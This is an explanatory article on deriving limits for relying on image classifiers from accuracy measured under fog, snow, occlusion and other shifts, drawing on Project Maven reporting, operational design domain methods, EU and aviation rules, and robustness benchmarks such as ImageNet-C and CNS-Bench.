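# Using measured accuracy loss under changed conditions to set limits on reliance on a classifier

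## Why a classifier's accuracy belongs to the conditions it was tested in

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example a photograph to "tank", "truck" or "neither". Developers usually summarize its performance by its accuracy, the share of test inputs it classifies correctly. Accuracy depends on which inputs they test. A model that does well on clear photographs can do much worse on foggy ones, or on vehicles that weren't in its training data, so anyone who plans to act on its answers has to find out where its accuracy drops. Engineers do this by measuring accuracy again under changed conditions and then recording where people may and may not rely on the model.

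Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying computer vision to drone footage. Bloomberg's podcast episode *Inside Project Maven, the US Military's Mysterious AI Project* (February 2024) reported that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identify a tank about 84% of the time, while Maven gets closer to 60%. It also reported that Maven's rate could fall "as low as thirty percent" when there was snow or cloud cover in the image, or when the system was searching for a new type of object.

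The retellings are more specific than the podcast. The Kyiv Independent's *NYT Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* reports that the figure fell to 30% in snow. The Brennan Center adds that the 60% was for good weather. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* links a fall below 30% to desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly. In the podcast, 30% is the bottom of a range that experts had described to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, and it covers snow, cloud and unfamiliar objects together. The podcast doesn't specify the weather for the 60%, the number of images, or whether the soldiers and the software looked at the same ones. "Around 30% in snow" is adequate shorthand for a bad case, but it is too imprecise to use for setting a limit.

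The figures are also out of date. The platform that houses Maven went through more than fifty rounds of improvement in the first ten months of its use for Ukraine alone, so the 60% applies to only one version. Manson's later reporting, for a book published in 2026, adds more about where the models were used than about when. According to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the book, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, because the background there was green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10 and 30% and began to recover only after contractors had retrained the models on new images of Russian tanks.

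A current accuracy figure for tank recognition is hard to find. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Army's 4th Infantry Division was trying out a tank recogniser after training it for a week on old vehicles that the soldiers use for target practice. ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* reports the division commander's view that it performs well on single targets, but gives no figure.

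### What a test score averages over

To compute accuracy, a tester runs the model on inputs whose correct class is already known and divides the number of correct answers by the number of inputs. Developers commonly set aside part of a collection as this test set and train the model on the rest. If the inputs are images, the model has never seen the ones in the test set, but they resemble the training images in weather, camera and most other things. An interviewee in Communications of the ACM, discussing self-driving cars, saw it as a general weakness of machine learning that results depend on how similar the new data are to the old.

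A condition is any describable circumstance of use that can change accuracy, such as fog, sensor noise or viewing angle. Every test set holds some mix of conditions, whether or not anyone wrote the mix down, and the overall score is a weighted average over it:

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ is the accuracy in condition 1, w₁ is the share of inputs from that condition, and the shares add up to 1. A hypothetical classifier gets 98% of clear images right and 68% of foggy ones.

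| Where the 1,000 images come from | Clear images | Foggy images | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's test set | 900, of which 882 correct | 100, of which 68 correct | 95% |
| A foggy coast | 400, of which 392 correct | 600, of which 408 correct | 80% |

The model is the same in both rows, and only the shares of clear air and fog differ. A buyer could not work out the second row from the 95% alone, because a rival model that scored 95% in both clear air and fog would tie with this one on the developer's test set but beat it by fifteen points on the coast.

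By the same arithmetic, the Maven average of 60% is consistent with different accuracies on snow-free images. If accuracy was 30% on snowy images and they made up a fifth of the images behind the average, accuracy on the rest must have been 67.5%. If none of the images were snowy, accuracy on snow-free images was 60%. The Brennan Center's phrase "good weather" in effect assumes that there was no snow.

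Someone who knows the operational profile, meaning how often each condition occurs in actual use, can put those shares into the formula to calculate the expected average accuracy. This works as long as accuracy within each condition stays constant, and often it will not. "Fog" covers everything from thin haze to fog too thick to see through, so the 68% is itself an average over fogs of different densities. A tester can address this by grading the condition by severity on a stated scale and reporting accuracy at each grade. Plotting those results gives a degradation curve. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) plots such curves for partly hidden vehicles, showing accuracy against the level of occlusion for several types of occlusion, including rain and snow.

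### Kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. It is useful to distinguish between kinds of shift because a test that detects one kind can miss another completely. Below, x is an input, y is its correct class, and P is how often something occurs.

Snow changes a classifier's inputs without changing the correct labels, which statisticians call covariate shift. The pictures look different, so P(x) changes, but a tank under snow is still a tank, so P(y | x), the right answer for a given picture, stays the same. *A Search and Detection Autonomous Drone System* (2022) tested this by superimposing falling snow on images from a search-and-rescue task and keeping their original labels. The accuracy of a simple convolutional network fell from 73.1% to 58.2%, while that of a ResNet, a deeper design, fell only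 from 94.3% to 89.7%. The accuracy lost to snow therefore depends on the model as well as the kind of snow.

Label shift is a change in how often each class occurs, P(y), while the appearance of each class, P(x | y), stays the same. It can do harm without lowering accuracy. For example, a recogniser might find 90% of tanks and raise a false alarm on 5% of images without one. On a test set that is half tanks, its accuracy is 92.5%, and about 95% of its alarms are right. If it then scans 10,000 images of countryside, of which 100 show a tank, it finds 90 of the tanks and raises 495 false alarms. Its accuracy rises to just under 95%, but only 15% of its alarms are right.

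The reported figures do not all measure the same thing. Bloomberg's 60% appears to be the share of tanks recognised. Kraus (2026) writes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, which is a share of alarms. The review's figure of ten incorrect detections per square kilometre in Ukraine also describes alarms, but it cannot be converted to a share without the number of correct detections. The share of alarms that are wrong changes with the amount of empty ground in view, even if the model and the weather stay the same.

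The relation between input and label, P(y | x), can also change, so that the same picture calls for a different answer. Statisticians call this concept shift. In the 4th Infantry Division's exercise, the right answer for a rusting hulk on the range is "tank", and that answer sets off a fire mission. On a battlefield, a hulk that looks just like it may be a vehicle that has already been destroyed, in which case "tank" would be the wrong answer. Only fresh labels from the new setting can expose this error. Adding snow or noise to the training pictures would not, because the altered pictures would keep their old labels.

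The last kind of change is a novel input, which belongs to none of the classes the model was trained on. A classifier that must assign every input to one of a fixed set of classes will always get such an input wrong. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson recalls that early Maven models mistook trees for people and, once, a cloud for a school bus. The cloud is an example of a novel input if the model had no class for clouds, but a model can also misclassify things it was trained to recognize.

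Real deployments tend to mix these kinds of shift. Manson says that in the Philippines the objects were different and the background was largely green, so the 30% figure there reflects both covariate shift and unfamiliar types of vehicles or people, in unknown proportions. More pictures of jungle would help with the background but might not help with the objects. Bloomberg's "snow or cloud cover" or "a new type of object" also combines the two kinds.

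### Two forms of reliance limit

A reliance limit states explicitly where people may act on a model's output and where they may not. "A human always makes the final decision" is not a reliance limit, because it doesn't specify when the human should distrust the output. Manson makes a similar point in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), calling that assurance insufficient and asking for concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and of decisions not to rely on one.

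A limit can rule out certain conditions, such as fog. People can write this limit before they deploy the system, and an operator who can see the weather can follow it. For automated vehicles, the written set of permitted conditions is called the operational design domain. Such a limit is imprecise, though. With the invented classifier above, ruling out fog excludes the 68% of foggy images that the model gets right and still allows the 2% of clear ones that it gets wrong.

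A limit can also apply to single inputs, ruling out reliance when confidence is low. Most classifiers produce a score along with each class, and the rule withholds any answer whose score falls below a threshold, which is called abstention. This can keep the answers for easy images in a foggy batch and withhold those for hard images in a clear batch. But the threshold was chosen on test data, and if fog causes errors without lowering the model's scores, the rule lets those errors through. The two kinds of limit combine well enough, and a cautious user might want both.

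Either way, the limit needs a tolerance, which is the highest error rate acceptable for the intended use. At a tolerance of 10%, the invented classifier passes in clear air, where its error rate is 2%, and fails in fog, where it is 32%. It also passes on the developer's overall average of 5%, so someone relying on that figure alone could approve it for use in fog. The tolerance depends on the use, not the model. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson relays the military's argument that a miss at sea hits water while a miss in a city hits civilians, so commanders would probably accept more risk at sea.

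Limits on reliance should also take account of the fallback, which is whatever takes over when people stop relying on the model, such as a person, another sensor or a safe stop. The Maven comparison puts soldiers' accuracy at 84% and the model's accuracy in snow at 30%, but it gives no separate figure for soldiers in snow. If soldiers also struggle in snow, handing snowy images to them would gain less than those figures suggest. For some uses, the right fallback may be to do nothing until the weather clears.

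### From measurement to limit

Most reliance limits are inferred from measured accuracy. For example, a classifier got 98% right in clear weather, so people may act on its output in clear weather. That inference needs four premises, even after the acceptable error rate is settled.

1. The tests resemble the use.
2. There are enough of them.
3. During use, someone or something can tell which condition holds.
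4. Nobody relies on the classifier by default in a condition that nobody has tested.

A lack of resemblance between the test and the job is the hardest of these problems to notice, because the score can be correct for the test without measuring performance on the job. Snow pasted onto a photograph, unlike real snow, does not cover the ground, hide a vehicle's tracks or settle on the camera. Similarly, a classifier trained for a week on the wrecks at one firing range may become excellent at recognising those particular wrecks.

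Testers can easily neglect to run enough tests, because the conditions that matter most are often rare. If a model classifies three of ten snowy images correctly, its measured accuracy on such images is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 7% to about 65%.

Recognizing which condition holds is harder for a drone boat with one camera than the example of fog suggests. Manson's sources found that a little ocean spray on the lens could make a model lose track of a ship. A rule against relying on the model when there is spray on the lens is useless unless a monitor or an attentive person can detect the spray. A monitor is a component that judges during use whether the system is still inside its limit. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with Maven's conclusions in quick succession, "Accept. Accept. Accept." A person working that way is probably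 not checking for spray. A limit based on the model's confidence only seems to avoid this problem. The score is always available, but the threshold's meaning comes from the test, so this limit depends even more on the conditions of use resembling those of the test.

Unlike the rest, the default for untested conditions is a rule that people adopt, so no measurement can confirm it. It determines whether a limit allows use in conditions the limit doesn't mention. "Not in fog", read permissively, allows use in snow, jungle and everything else that nobody thought of, while "only in clear desert daylight" forbids use in any other conditions until someone has tested them. The permissive reading risks a failure like Maven's collapse in the Philippines. But a strict default would have kept Maven's detections out of use in the first weeks of the invasion of Ukraine, when demand for them was greatest,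 because nobody had models fit for snow and Russian armour. Manson writes that retraining took time, and that an army hoping to use AI in the opening days of a war may not have that time. A commander could reasonably decide to use a weak detector anyway, with people checking every hit, but this should be recorded as a decision to accept an unmeasured error rate.

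## Listing the conditions, and what regulators require to be listed

A rule that forbids use outside tested conditions needs a written list of those conditions. In automated driving, this list is called the operational design domain (ODD). Under standard J3016 from the engineering society SAE International, an ODD can include limits on weather, place and time of day. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposed writing ODDs for AI systems in general, because most audits of algorithms examine a system's overall properties without specifying where it will operate.

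Khlaaf also borrows a distinction from software safety that helps explain why an overall failure rate is not enough. Electrical parts fail at random, so engineers can plan around an average. Software failures are systematic, meaning the same cause produces the same failure until someone changes the design. A classifier that can't cope with fog also fails systematically, getting image after image wrong on foggy mornings instead of spreading its errors evenly over the year.

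### Writing the list by hand

Experts usually write an ODD before there is much of a system to test. They name the factors that might matter, give each a range or a few levels, and strike out combinations that can't occur or that the system won't have to handle. For road vehicles, the British specification PAS 1883 and the later international standard ISO 34503 sort the factors under three headings. Scenery includes road type and junctions, environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles and light, and dynamic elements cover traffic and the vehicle's own motion. The ODD for an image classifier also needs entries for the sensor and for the object to be detected.

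The ranges of individual parameters are often easier to list than the relations between parameters. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, call the parameters and their ranges the taxonomy of an ODD, and the relations its ontology. An aircraft's landing speed, for example, depends on the weather and the visibility. They consider such relations almost impossible to define beforehand when a process as complex as weather is involved.

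A short, hypothetical list for a tank recogniser on a drone might look like this.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | over 10 km | 2–10 km | 500 m–2 km | under 500 m |
| Distance to the vehicle | under 500 m | 500 m–1 km | 1–2 km | over 2 km |
| Ground | dry soil | green vegetation | patchy snow | full snow |
| Light | full sun | overcast | dusk | night |
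| Share of the vehicle hidden | none | under 25% | 25–50% | over 50% |

Five factors at four levels each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, or cells. Some are impossible. For example, a camera can't see a tank a kilometre away through fog that limits visibility to 500 metres. Such conflicts rule out four of the sixteen pairings of visibility with distance. Each pairing covers 64 cells, so 768 cells remain. Ten images per cell would be far too few to measure accuracy, but even that would require 7,680 labelled images, including some of half-hidden tanks in patchy snow at dusk. Adding a sixth factor with four levels, such as viewing angle, would multiply the number of cells and images by four.

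Software testers commonly shrink such a grid by covering every pairing of levels instead of every full combination. For the 1,024-cell grid, before any exclusions, sixteen well-chosen combinations are enough. There are 160 possible pairings, and each combination contains ten of them. However, each pairing then appears with only one setting of the other three factors. If the recogniser fails only when snow, dusk and partial cover coincide, sixteen combinations can easily miss the failure.

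### Noise, blur and weather

A soldier can tell full snow from patchy snow, but faults in the image itself are harder to name. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by where they arise and what they look like. A fault can arise in the environment, the sensor and its optics, the processing that turns the sensor's signal into a picture file, or the transfer of data through the system. The taxonomy lists eleven kinds of visual effect, including noise, blur, weather and occlusion, and combines causes and effects into twelve groups. The usual noise tests fall under the sensor, while fog, snow and frost fall under the environment.

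The list should include the cause of each condition. Blur, for example, can have several causes. An out-of-focus lens blurs objects according to their depth, movement during the exposure smears them along its direction, and the camera's software can smooth the picture, often evenly across the frame. A detector that withstands the artificial blur in a standard test may still fail on a moving camera. The cause is also more useful to whoever has to apply the limit, because an operator can read off a drone's speed and its camera's exposure time but has no instrument that measures blur.

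Some conditions fit more than one group, and Becker and colleagues treat the choice of group as a convention. They place a "spatter" test under weather and a "lens obstruction" test under occlusion, and the ocean spray that made a drone boat's model lose track of a ship could go under either. For an ODD, including water on the lens matters much more than which group it goes in.

Severity levels are a more serious problem. Benchmarks usually grade each fault from 1 to 5, but the same level can stand for different amounts of damage in different programs. Becker and colleagues measured how far each level alters a picture, using among other measures the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the altered image with the original pixel by pixel and falls as the damage grows. They compared "Gaussian blur" in two programs. The version from ImageNet-C, a widely used set of artificially spoiled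 photographs, gave 27.5 decibels at level 1. The version from ARNIQA, a model for judging image quality, left the picture unchanged at level 1 and reached 27.4 decibels only at level 3. Even within one program, a higher level doesn't always mean more damage. ImageNet-C's frost altered pictures more at level 3 (9.7 decibels) than at level 4 (10.3). A limit that permits use "up to blur level 2" is therefore ambiguous unless it also names the program, and a physical unit would be better still.

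The benchmark in the same work applies 59 effects at five levels to 5,000 photographs, one effect at a time, producing 1.475 million test images. Testing combinations would require many more. Real images can be both noisy and blurred, and the order matters because blurring a noisy picture gives a different result from adding noise to a blurred one. Applying two different effects in sequence, each at any of its five levels, would give 85,550 combinations per photograph.

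### Deriving the domain from recorded data

If experts can't specify how the parameters relate, they can derive the boundary from records of past operation. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) takes a data-centred approach for aviation and contrasts it with driving, where engineers build the ODD from scenarios. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, have since developed a method that gives the same boundary whatever the order of the records.

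Each record becomes a point whose coordinates are the measured parameters, such as speed and altitude. The method first merges records that the instruments can't tell apart, so that an hour spent in one state counts no more than a minute. It also sets some records aside for later. The points that remain are the anchors, and each gets a kernel, a function that equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

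αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ [(x₁ − xᵢ₁)²/vᵢ₁ + … + (xₙ − xᵢₙ)²/vᵢₙ])

Here x is the condition in question, xᵢ is the anchor, and each v is the square of the kernel's width along one parameter. The widths are set from the spacing of the data. An anchor with close neighbours gets a kernel wide enough to span the usual gaps between points, while an isolated anchor gets a narrow one, so a single stray record covers little of the parameter space.

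The kernels then combine into one membership score:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

If two anchors each give a condition 0.5 and all the others give it 0, the condition's score is 0.75. A third anchor at 0.5 would raise it to 0.875. The score cannot exceed 1, however many anchors are nearby.

When some points are already known to lie outside the domain, such as states in which the system must never operate, the engineers set a ceiling for the score at those points, for example 0.01. The algorithm finds the outside point with the highest score, shrinks the kernel that contributes most to that score by a fixed factor, and repeats until every outside point is under the ceiling. For example, an outside point one width from a lone anchor has a score of 0.61. Halving v four times lowers the score to 0.37, 0.14, 0.02 and then 0.0003, which is under the ceiling.

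The method then uses the records it had set aside to set the threshold that separates inside from outside. The engineers choose how often they can accept a valid condition being excluded. With 99 reserved records and a limit of 10%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. A new record from the same source then has at most a 10% chance of falling below it. Calibration matters a great deal when there are many parameters. In one artificial domain with five parameters and 1,000 anchors, a fixed threshold of 0.5 let in 86% of the points that belonged outside. Calibrated thresholds kept out at least 93% of such points in tests that included the same domain.

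Christensen and colleagues tried the method on a prototype aircraft collision-warning system whose true domain they knew. For its vertical component, with 622,110 anchors, over 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the domain. But at the calibrated threshold it accepted only 59% of the points inside the domain, and only 46% for the horizontal component, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domain.

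They also tested whether the method could leave a hole in the region it accepts. To create the hole, they removed the states in which two aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest approach. A convex hull, the tightest shape without dents that encloses all the anchors, wrongly accepted 55% of test points from the hole. The kernels accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when the algorithm was given known points in the hole and could shrink the kernels away from them.

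These results are good for finding where data exist, but they don't show where a model is accurate, because the formulas don't include accuracy. If a drone unit flew all winter and its recogniser missed most of the tanks, the derived domain would still include snow, and it would exclude a clear desert that the unit never visited, even if the recogniser would have done well there. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions stay inside the domain if the data contain them, and they want separate evidence of safety. A tester could enter the conditions in which the classifier failed as outside points, but would first need accuracy measurements, which the method doesn't supply. The shrinking also guarantees exclusion only at the points entered, so untested bad conditions nearby may remain inside.

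### How a list can fail

Even with data, experts still have to think of the factors, which is the hardest part of the job. The kernels cover only the parameters somebody chose to record. If nobody logged the colour of the ground, a flight over desert and a flight over jungle at the same height and visibility would have identical parameters, and the method would have treated the Philippines as familiar conditions for Maven. Handwritten lists can also miss factors, and they tend to reflect their writers' trades. A list by people who think about weather may leave out the camera's memory and cabling, yet Becker and colleagues found that faults of this sort cause abrupt failures that the usual artificial tests represent poorly. The best remedy is probably to look for what a system's real errors have in common, though this can be done only after those errors have caused harm.

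Other factors are easy to name but impossible to check in use, such as the one in the last row of the tank table, how much of the tank a hedge conceals. A tester can work this out because they know where the tank is, but nobody in the field can know it until the tank has been found. The limit therefore has to rely on something an operator or an instrument can observe, such as wooded ground, even if that matches the real cause of error only loosely.

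Levels can also be too coarse. Suppose that within the visibility level from 500 metres to 2 kilometres, the recogniser gets 95% right near the clear end and 55% right near 500 metres. If nine tenths of the test images come from the clear end, accuracy for the level is 91%, which passes at a tolerance of 10%. But when visibility stays close to 500 metres, 45% of the answers will be wrong. Finer levels would expose this, but using eight levels per factor instead of four would increase the grid from 1,024 cells to 32,768. It is better to split only the levels within which accuracy changes quickly, though testers need some measurements to identify them.

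### What the rules require

Current rules mostly require a description of the conditions, and seldom a measured accuracy for each. In the European Commission's consolidated text of the EU's AI Act, for example, *Article 13* requires the instructions for use of a high-risk system to state the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect. The instructions must also give "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect that level. *Article 15* requires the provider to declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used, and to make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults arising in its environment.

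On a plain reading, a provider could satisfy the part about circumstances by writing "accuracy 95%; fog and snow may reduce accuracy", without giving a figure for either condition. The only breakdown of accuracy the Act mentions is by persons or groups of persons, which is useful for a system that screens job applicants but not very useful for one that processes images of roads. The provider's technical file must contain more. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists test logs and signed test reports, so an inspector could find accuracy in fog there if the provider had measured it. The annex doesn't require the provider to measure it, and the file isn't addressed to customers, so a buyer who wants the figure for fog will have to ask for it.

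None of these duties applies yet. They take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure among the Annex III uses, and medical devices, toys and lifts among the Annex I products. It adds that a system already on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so some classifiers sold in 2027 may never have to comply.

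Technical standards could still turn the general wording into stricter requirements, because a system that follows an official European standard counts as meeting the corresponding requirement. But the standards bodies have missed two deadlines, and by October 2026 they had published only one such standard, on quality management. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not have applied to Maven.

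Aviation comes closer to requiring evidence. Stefani and colleagues (2026) report that under current guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), an applicant seeking to certify an AI component must demonstrate the "completeness" of its ODD. The applicant therefore needs evidence of how well the domain is covered as well as a description of it, but does not need an accuracy figure for each part. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, find that EASA sets high-level objectives but offers limited guidance on turning assumptions about operation into an ODD for the component.

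EASA's rules are also still in draft. EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on the third issue of its AI concept paper, which extends EASA's guidance to advanced automation. Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 would set detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. An overview that EASA presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026 still listed both documents by their proposal titles.

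The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated driving, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, required the manufacturer to describe the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD) and show through scenario tests and a safety audit that the vehicle copes within it. This is measured evidence, but it covers the behaviour of the whole vehicle, and a manufacturer can pass without publishing how often the camera's classifier is right in heavy rain. The regulation also suggested a safety target of about one death per ten million hours of operation. Like an overall test score, this target averages over conditions and can hide poor performance in some of them.

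The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has come closest to asking for accuracy under each condition. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommended that labelling describe a device's performance and known limitations, and that developers validate performance in subgroups. These can include different clinical sites and imaging equipment as well as different kinds of patient. The make of scanner is a condition for an X-ray classifier, much as fog is for a drone, so a developer who followed the advice would have an accuracy figure for each scanner tested. But FDA guidance of this kind only makes recommendations, and the developer still chooses which subgroups to examine.

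## Measuring the loss with simulated noise, weather and occlusion

Few of these rules give a buyer an accuracy figure for fog, so someone has to measure it. The cheapest way is to add simulated fog to photographs that already have labels. A tester runs the model on the original photographs, runs it again with thin fog added, and repeats with thicker fog until almost nothing is visible. Each run gives one point on the degradation curve. Because the scenes and labels stay the same, any drop in accuracy between runs comes from the fog.

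A tester can measure a classifier's accuracy at several densities of simulated fog in an afternoon, while collecting images of real fog at those densities might take a winter. But the resulting accuracy curve is for simulated fog, which may not look much like real fog.

### ImageNet-C and its two error scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) turned this procedure into a standard test, ImageNet-C, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. The test starts from the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection of pictures sorted into 1,000 classes. A program applies 15 corruptions to each photograph at five severities, producing 75 corrupted versions.

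| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise, impulse noise (as from bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged training on these corruptions and asked researchers who did so to disclose it.

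They also defined two scores. For one corruption, such as fog, let E₁ to E₅ be the model's error rates at the five severities and E₀ its error rate on clean pictures. Let B₀ to B₅ be the same figures for a baseline, for which they chose AlexNet, a network from 2012. The corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + B₄ + B₅)

Dividing by the baseline's errors adjusts for the fact that some corruptions are harder than others. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, or mCE. The relative corruption error counts only the errors that the corruption adds:

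Relative CE = [(E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)] / [(B₁ − B₀) + … + (B₅ − B₀)]

The two scores can point in opposite directions, as these invented error rates show.

| | Clean | Fog 1 | Fog 2 | Fog 3 | Fog 4 | Fog 5 | Sum over fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | 10% | 12% | 18% | 27% | 38% | 55% | 150 |
| Baseline | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 275 |

The new classifier's corruption error is 150/275, or 55%, so it makes slightly more than half as many mistakes in fog as the baseline. Its relative corruption error is (150 − 50)/(275 − 200), or 133%, because fog adds an average of 20 percentage points to its error rate and only 15 to the baseline's.

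Real models showed a similar pattern. ResNet-50, which is much more accurate than AlexNet on clean pictures, had an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness had barely changed between the two, and that most of the apparent progress came from higher accuracy on clean pictures. Some larger designs did improve on both scores. ResNeXt-101, for example, reached 62.2% and 80.1%.

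Neither score is much use for setting a reliance limit. The 55% above is a ratio to another model's errors, and the new classifier's actual error rate in fog ranges from 12% to 55%. Someone who can tolerate a 20% error rate needs to know that the classifier exceeds it between levels 2 and 3, which the ratio doesn't show. A tester also can't compare corruption errors across conditions, such as ResNet-50's 57% under brightness changes and 89% under frosted-glass blur, because each has a different denominator. The scores are fine for ranking models, but a tester setting a limit should keep the raw error rates.

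Recent models score far lower. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced an image model of that name, compared several models by training a simple linear classifier on top of each. On ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, DINOv3 scored 19.6, PEcore 22.7 and SigLIP 2 30.0. These are probably mean corruption errors, in which case DINOv3's is about a quarter of ResNet-50's. A buyer who went by accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures would have ranked DINOv3 last of the three, because its accuracy was 88.4%, against 89.3% for PEcore and 89.1% for SigLIP 2.

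### Generated weather and failure points

ImageNet-C's snow is a layer over a finished photograph. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, generated whole snowy scenes instead. They used Stable Diffusion, a program that makes a picture from random noise in many small steps, guided by text. For each class and each kind of change, they trained a small add-on that captures the difference between, say, "dog" and "dog in snow". They then added it to the generator at an adjustable strength:

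θ* = θ + s × θ_add-on

θ stands for the generator's original parameters and s is the scale. At s = 0 the generator draws an ordinary dog, and at s = 2.5, the highest scale in the main test, it draws one in heavy snow. The add-on stays off for the first quarter of the steps, which keeps the layout of the scene much the same as the snow increases.

The benchmark has 14 such shifts. Six are weather or dirty air (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm) and eight are styles such as cartoon, painting and tattoo. It covers 100 ImageNet classes with 192,168 pictures, and Dünkel and colleagues ran more than 40 classifiers on it. The table gives the average percent accuracy of four of these classifiers over all 14 shifts.

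| Classifier | Scale 0 | Scale 1 | Scale 1.5 | Scale 2 | Scale 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 87 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 69 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 87 | 88 | 87 | 86 | 81 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 |

ResNet-50 starts four points ahead of CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, and finishes nine points behind. The two ViT-B/16 models have the same network design and start with equal scores, but end twelve points apart. Dünkel and colleagues found that model rankings can also reverse within a single type of shift. Under the painting style, a plain vision transformer beat its rivals at low shift scales but did worse than them at high ones. A tester who checks one severity may therefore pick the wrong model for another.

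For a single picture, they define the failure point as the smallest scale at which the classifier gets it wrong:

failure point = min{s : f(X(s)) ≠ c}

A classifier's failure point for a picture is the lowest tested scale of change at which it gets the class wrong. If it recognises a dog at scales 0, 0.5 and 1 but misses it at 1.5, the failure point is 1.5. Across many pictures, failures built up gradually under snow. Under the cartoon style, most came at around 1.5, perhaps because the classifiers began to answer "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class.

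The spread of failure points matters for setting a limit because people misjudge severity. An operator who mistakes moderate snow for light snow loses a little accuracy if failures build up gradually, but can get mostly wrong answers if they cluster at one scale. The failure point records only the first error, however. A classifier may miss a dog at scale 1.5 and recognise it again at scale 2, so the share of pictures that have failed at least once by a given scale can be higher than the error rate at that scale.

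Dünkel and colleagues also compared their generated weather images with real photographs from OOD-CV, a collection that covers ten kinds of object and labels conditions such as weather. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training pictures and tested it on both sets. Its accuracy on the generated pictures stayed near 95% up to scale 1.5 and fell from scale 2, with fog reducing it most. Accuracy fell further on the real photographs. The team explains that these also differ in image quality, size and noise, so weather accounts for only part of the loss. The generated weather may also be too mild. A limit based on the generated pictures would have allowed too much reliance on the classifier for those photographs, but more field data is needed to tell how well simulated losses predict real ones.

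### Hiding part of the object

Occlusion has a more natural unit than snow does, the share of the object that is hidden. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) reports a test that placed a black rectangle over each object and enlarged the rectangle in steps of 10% of the object's bounding box, the frame drawn tightly around the object. The model had to judge which way the object was facing, to within 30 degrees. This isn't classification, so the figures don't carry over to a tank recogniser, but the way accuracy changed with occlusion is instructive.

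| Share of the box covered | 0% | about 40% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.8% | 74.8% | 70.8% | 44.0% | 20.4% |

Covering the first half of the box lowered accuracy by nine points, and covering the next 30% lowered it by another fifty. A tester who stopped at half would have thought the model handled occlusion well. The hypothetical condition list for the tank recogniser has the same weakness, because its top level, "over 50%" hidden, would average together accuracies such as 70% and 20%.

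Accuracy evidently depends on what does the hiding and where it sits, as well as on how much is hidden. The same model scored 44.0% with a rectangle covering 70%, but 63.0% on a separate set of pictures with 60–80% occlusion.

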